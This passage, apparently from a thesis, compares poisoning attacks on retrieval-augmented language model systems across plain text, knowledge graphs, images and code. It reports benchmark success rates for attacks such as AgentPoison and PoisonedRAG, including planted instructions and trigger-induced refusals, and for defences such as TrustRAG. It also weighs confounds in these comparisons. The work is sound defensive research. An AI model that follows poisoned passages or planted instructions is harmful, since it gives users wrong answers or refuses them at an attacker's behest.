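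One attack can also affect many questions in a plain text collection. The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes three attacks designed to make a system refuse every question that contains a trigger phrase. The most effective, AgentPoison, caused refusals for 99–100% of such questions on four of five standard test sets and for none on the fifth. The other two caused refusals for at most 35% of questions on any set. Zhang and colleagues attribute AgentPoison's success to the design of its trigger, which ordinary users may never type.

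Knowledge graphs differ from text in that one poisoned relation can lead several questions to specific wrong answers without an unusual phrase in any of them, provided their answers all depend on that relation. An image optimised against a set of questions can displace genuine evidence for nearly all of them even if they share no fact, because of its position in the retriever's embedding space. In code, a planted function usually serves one request, while a harmful package can end up in many programs.

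### Checks on structured sources and on prose

Schema rules can reject a birthplace that isn't a place, but not a false university that fits the schema. Code allows a more decisive check, because software can compare every package name with an approved list. Both checks help only when the attacker makes a mistake they cover. The thesis's table of official values, for example, could not catch false claims about when a rule applied.

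Text can also be defended. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on plain text RAG. The best, TrustRAG, combines filtering with other changes to the system. On NQ, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5% and raised accuracy from 27% to 68%. RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of passages and combines the results, reduced the success rate to 31%. The other five left it at 57% or higher. None of the schema checks described earlier has a comparable result against a planned attack.

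A serious weakness of TrustRAG is that its filter can discard the genuine passages that make a collection safe. In the version of NQ with the most added correct passages, the filter wrongly flagged 99% of genuine passages during the PoisonedRAG attack. Without any defence, that attack succeeded on only 3% of questions in this version.

### Retrieval design as a rival explanation

Zhang and colleagues also ran all 13 attacks on six text systems that are more elaborate than plain text RAG but don't use a graph. On NQ, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions with plain text RAG, 48–70% with five of the six systems, and 11% with the sixth, FLARE.

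FLARE skips retrieval when it seems unnecessary, so poison reaches the model less often. The 51-point drop is larger than the one Chen and colleagues measured for PoisonedRAG in the local search of either GraphRAG or LightRAG. But FLARE also misses good evidence when it skips retrieval. In the version of NQ with the most correct passages, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly under the same attack, while plain text RAG answered 89%.

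Conversation had a similar effect. When users reached the target question over several turns and the system rewrote it before searching, PoisonedRAG succeeded 44% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Planted instructions succeeded 17% of the time, down from 94% for single questions. Rewriting the question made passages designed for the original wording harder to find.

Some of the protection that graphs appear to offer may therefore come from how graph systems search. An experiment that changed the source but kept the retrieval method as similar as possible would help separate the effects of the two.

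### Why the figures give no general verdict

Success rates from different papers can support opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues report that PoisonedRAG succeeded on 58.7% of NQ questions in LightRAG's local search. The graph seems to offer substantial protection when that rate is compared with the 97% in the original PoisonedRAG paper, but almost none when it is compared with the 62% that Zhang and colleagues measured on plain text. Neither comparison is sound, because the questions, models and scoring all differ.

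The attackers' access differs just as much. KEPo-Single adds one text per question, LogicPoison rewrites names throughout the collection, and the KG-RAG attack writes triples directly into the graph. A higher success rate may therefore reflect greater access rather than a source that is easier to poison.

Most of the collections are also small. Adding correct passages to NQ protected plain text RAG far more than most defences did, but nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with a graph. A larger collection might dilute a planted relation, or it might increase the number of questions that depend on it.

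Most models in the side-by-side comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and the choice of model can matter more than the choice of source. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on agents, AgentPoison succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer model might be better at resolving the conflicts that graph attacks create, or might follow a false chain of facts more reliably.

For images, the same benchmark comes closest to offering a comparison. Zhang and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to image-text pairs, and with GPT-4o-mini the adapted attack succeeded on 81% of InfoSeek questions, compared with 62% for the original attack on NQ. This doesn't show that images are easier to poison, because the InfoSeek questions include a photograph, come from a different test set and require a different retriever. Success also depends heavily on the choice of picture. In the earlier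 Poisoned-MRAG experiments, a version of PoisonedRAG with a generated picture never succeeded on InfoSeek.

Zhang and colleagues point out that weak links between pictures and their text let an attacker change only the words, which turns the attack into an ordinary text attack. To compare the two formats fairly, researchers would store the same facts as passages and as captioned pictures, ask the same questions of both, and give the attacker the same budget and knowledge.

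Even that design would not work for code, because a code attack succeeds when the program works but is unsafe, and models often write unsafe code without any poison.
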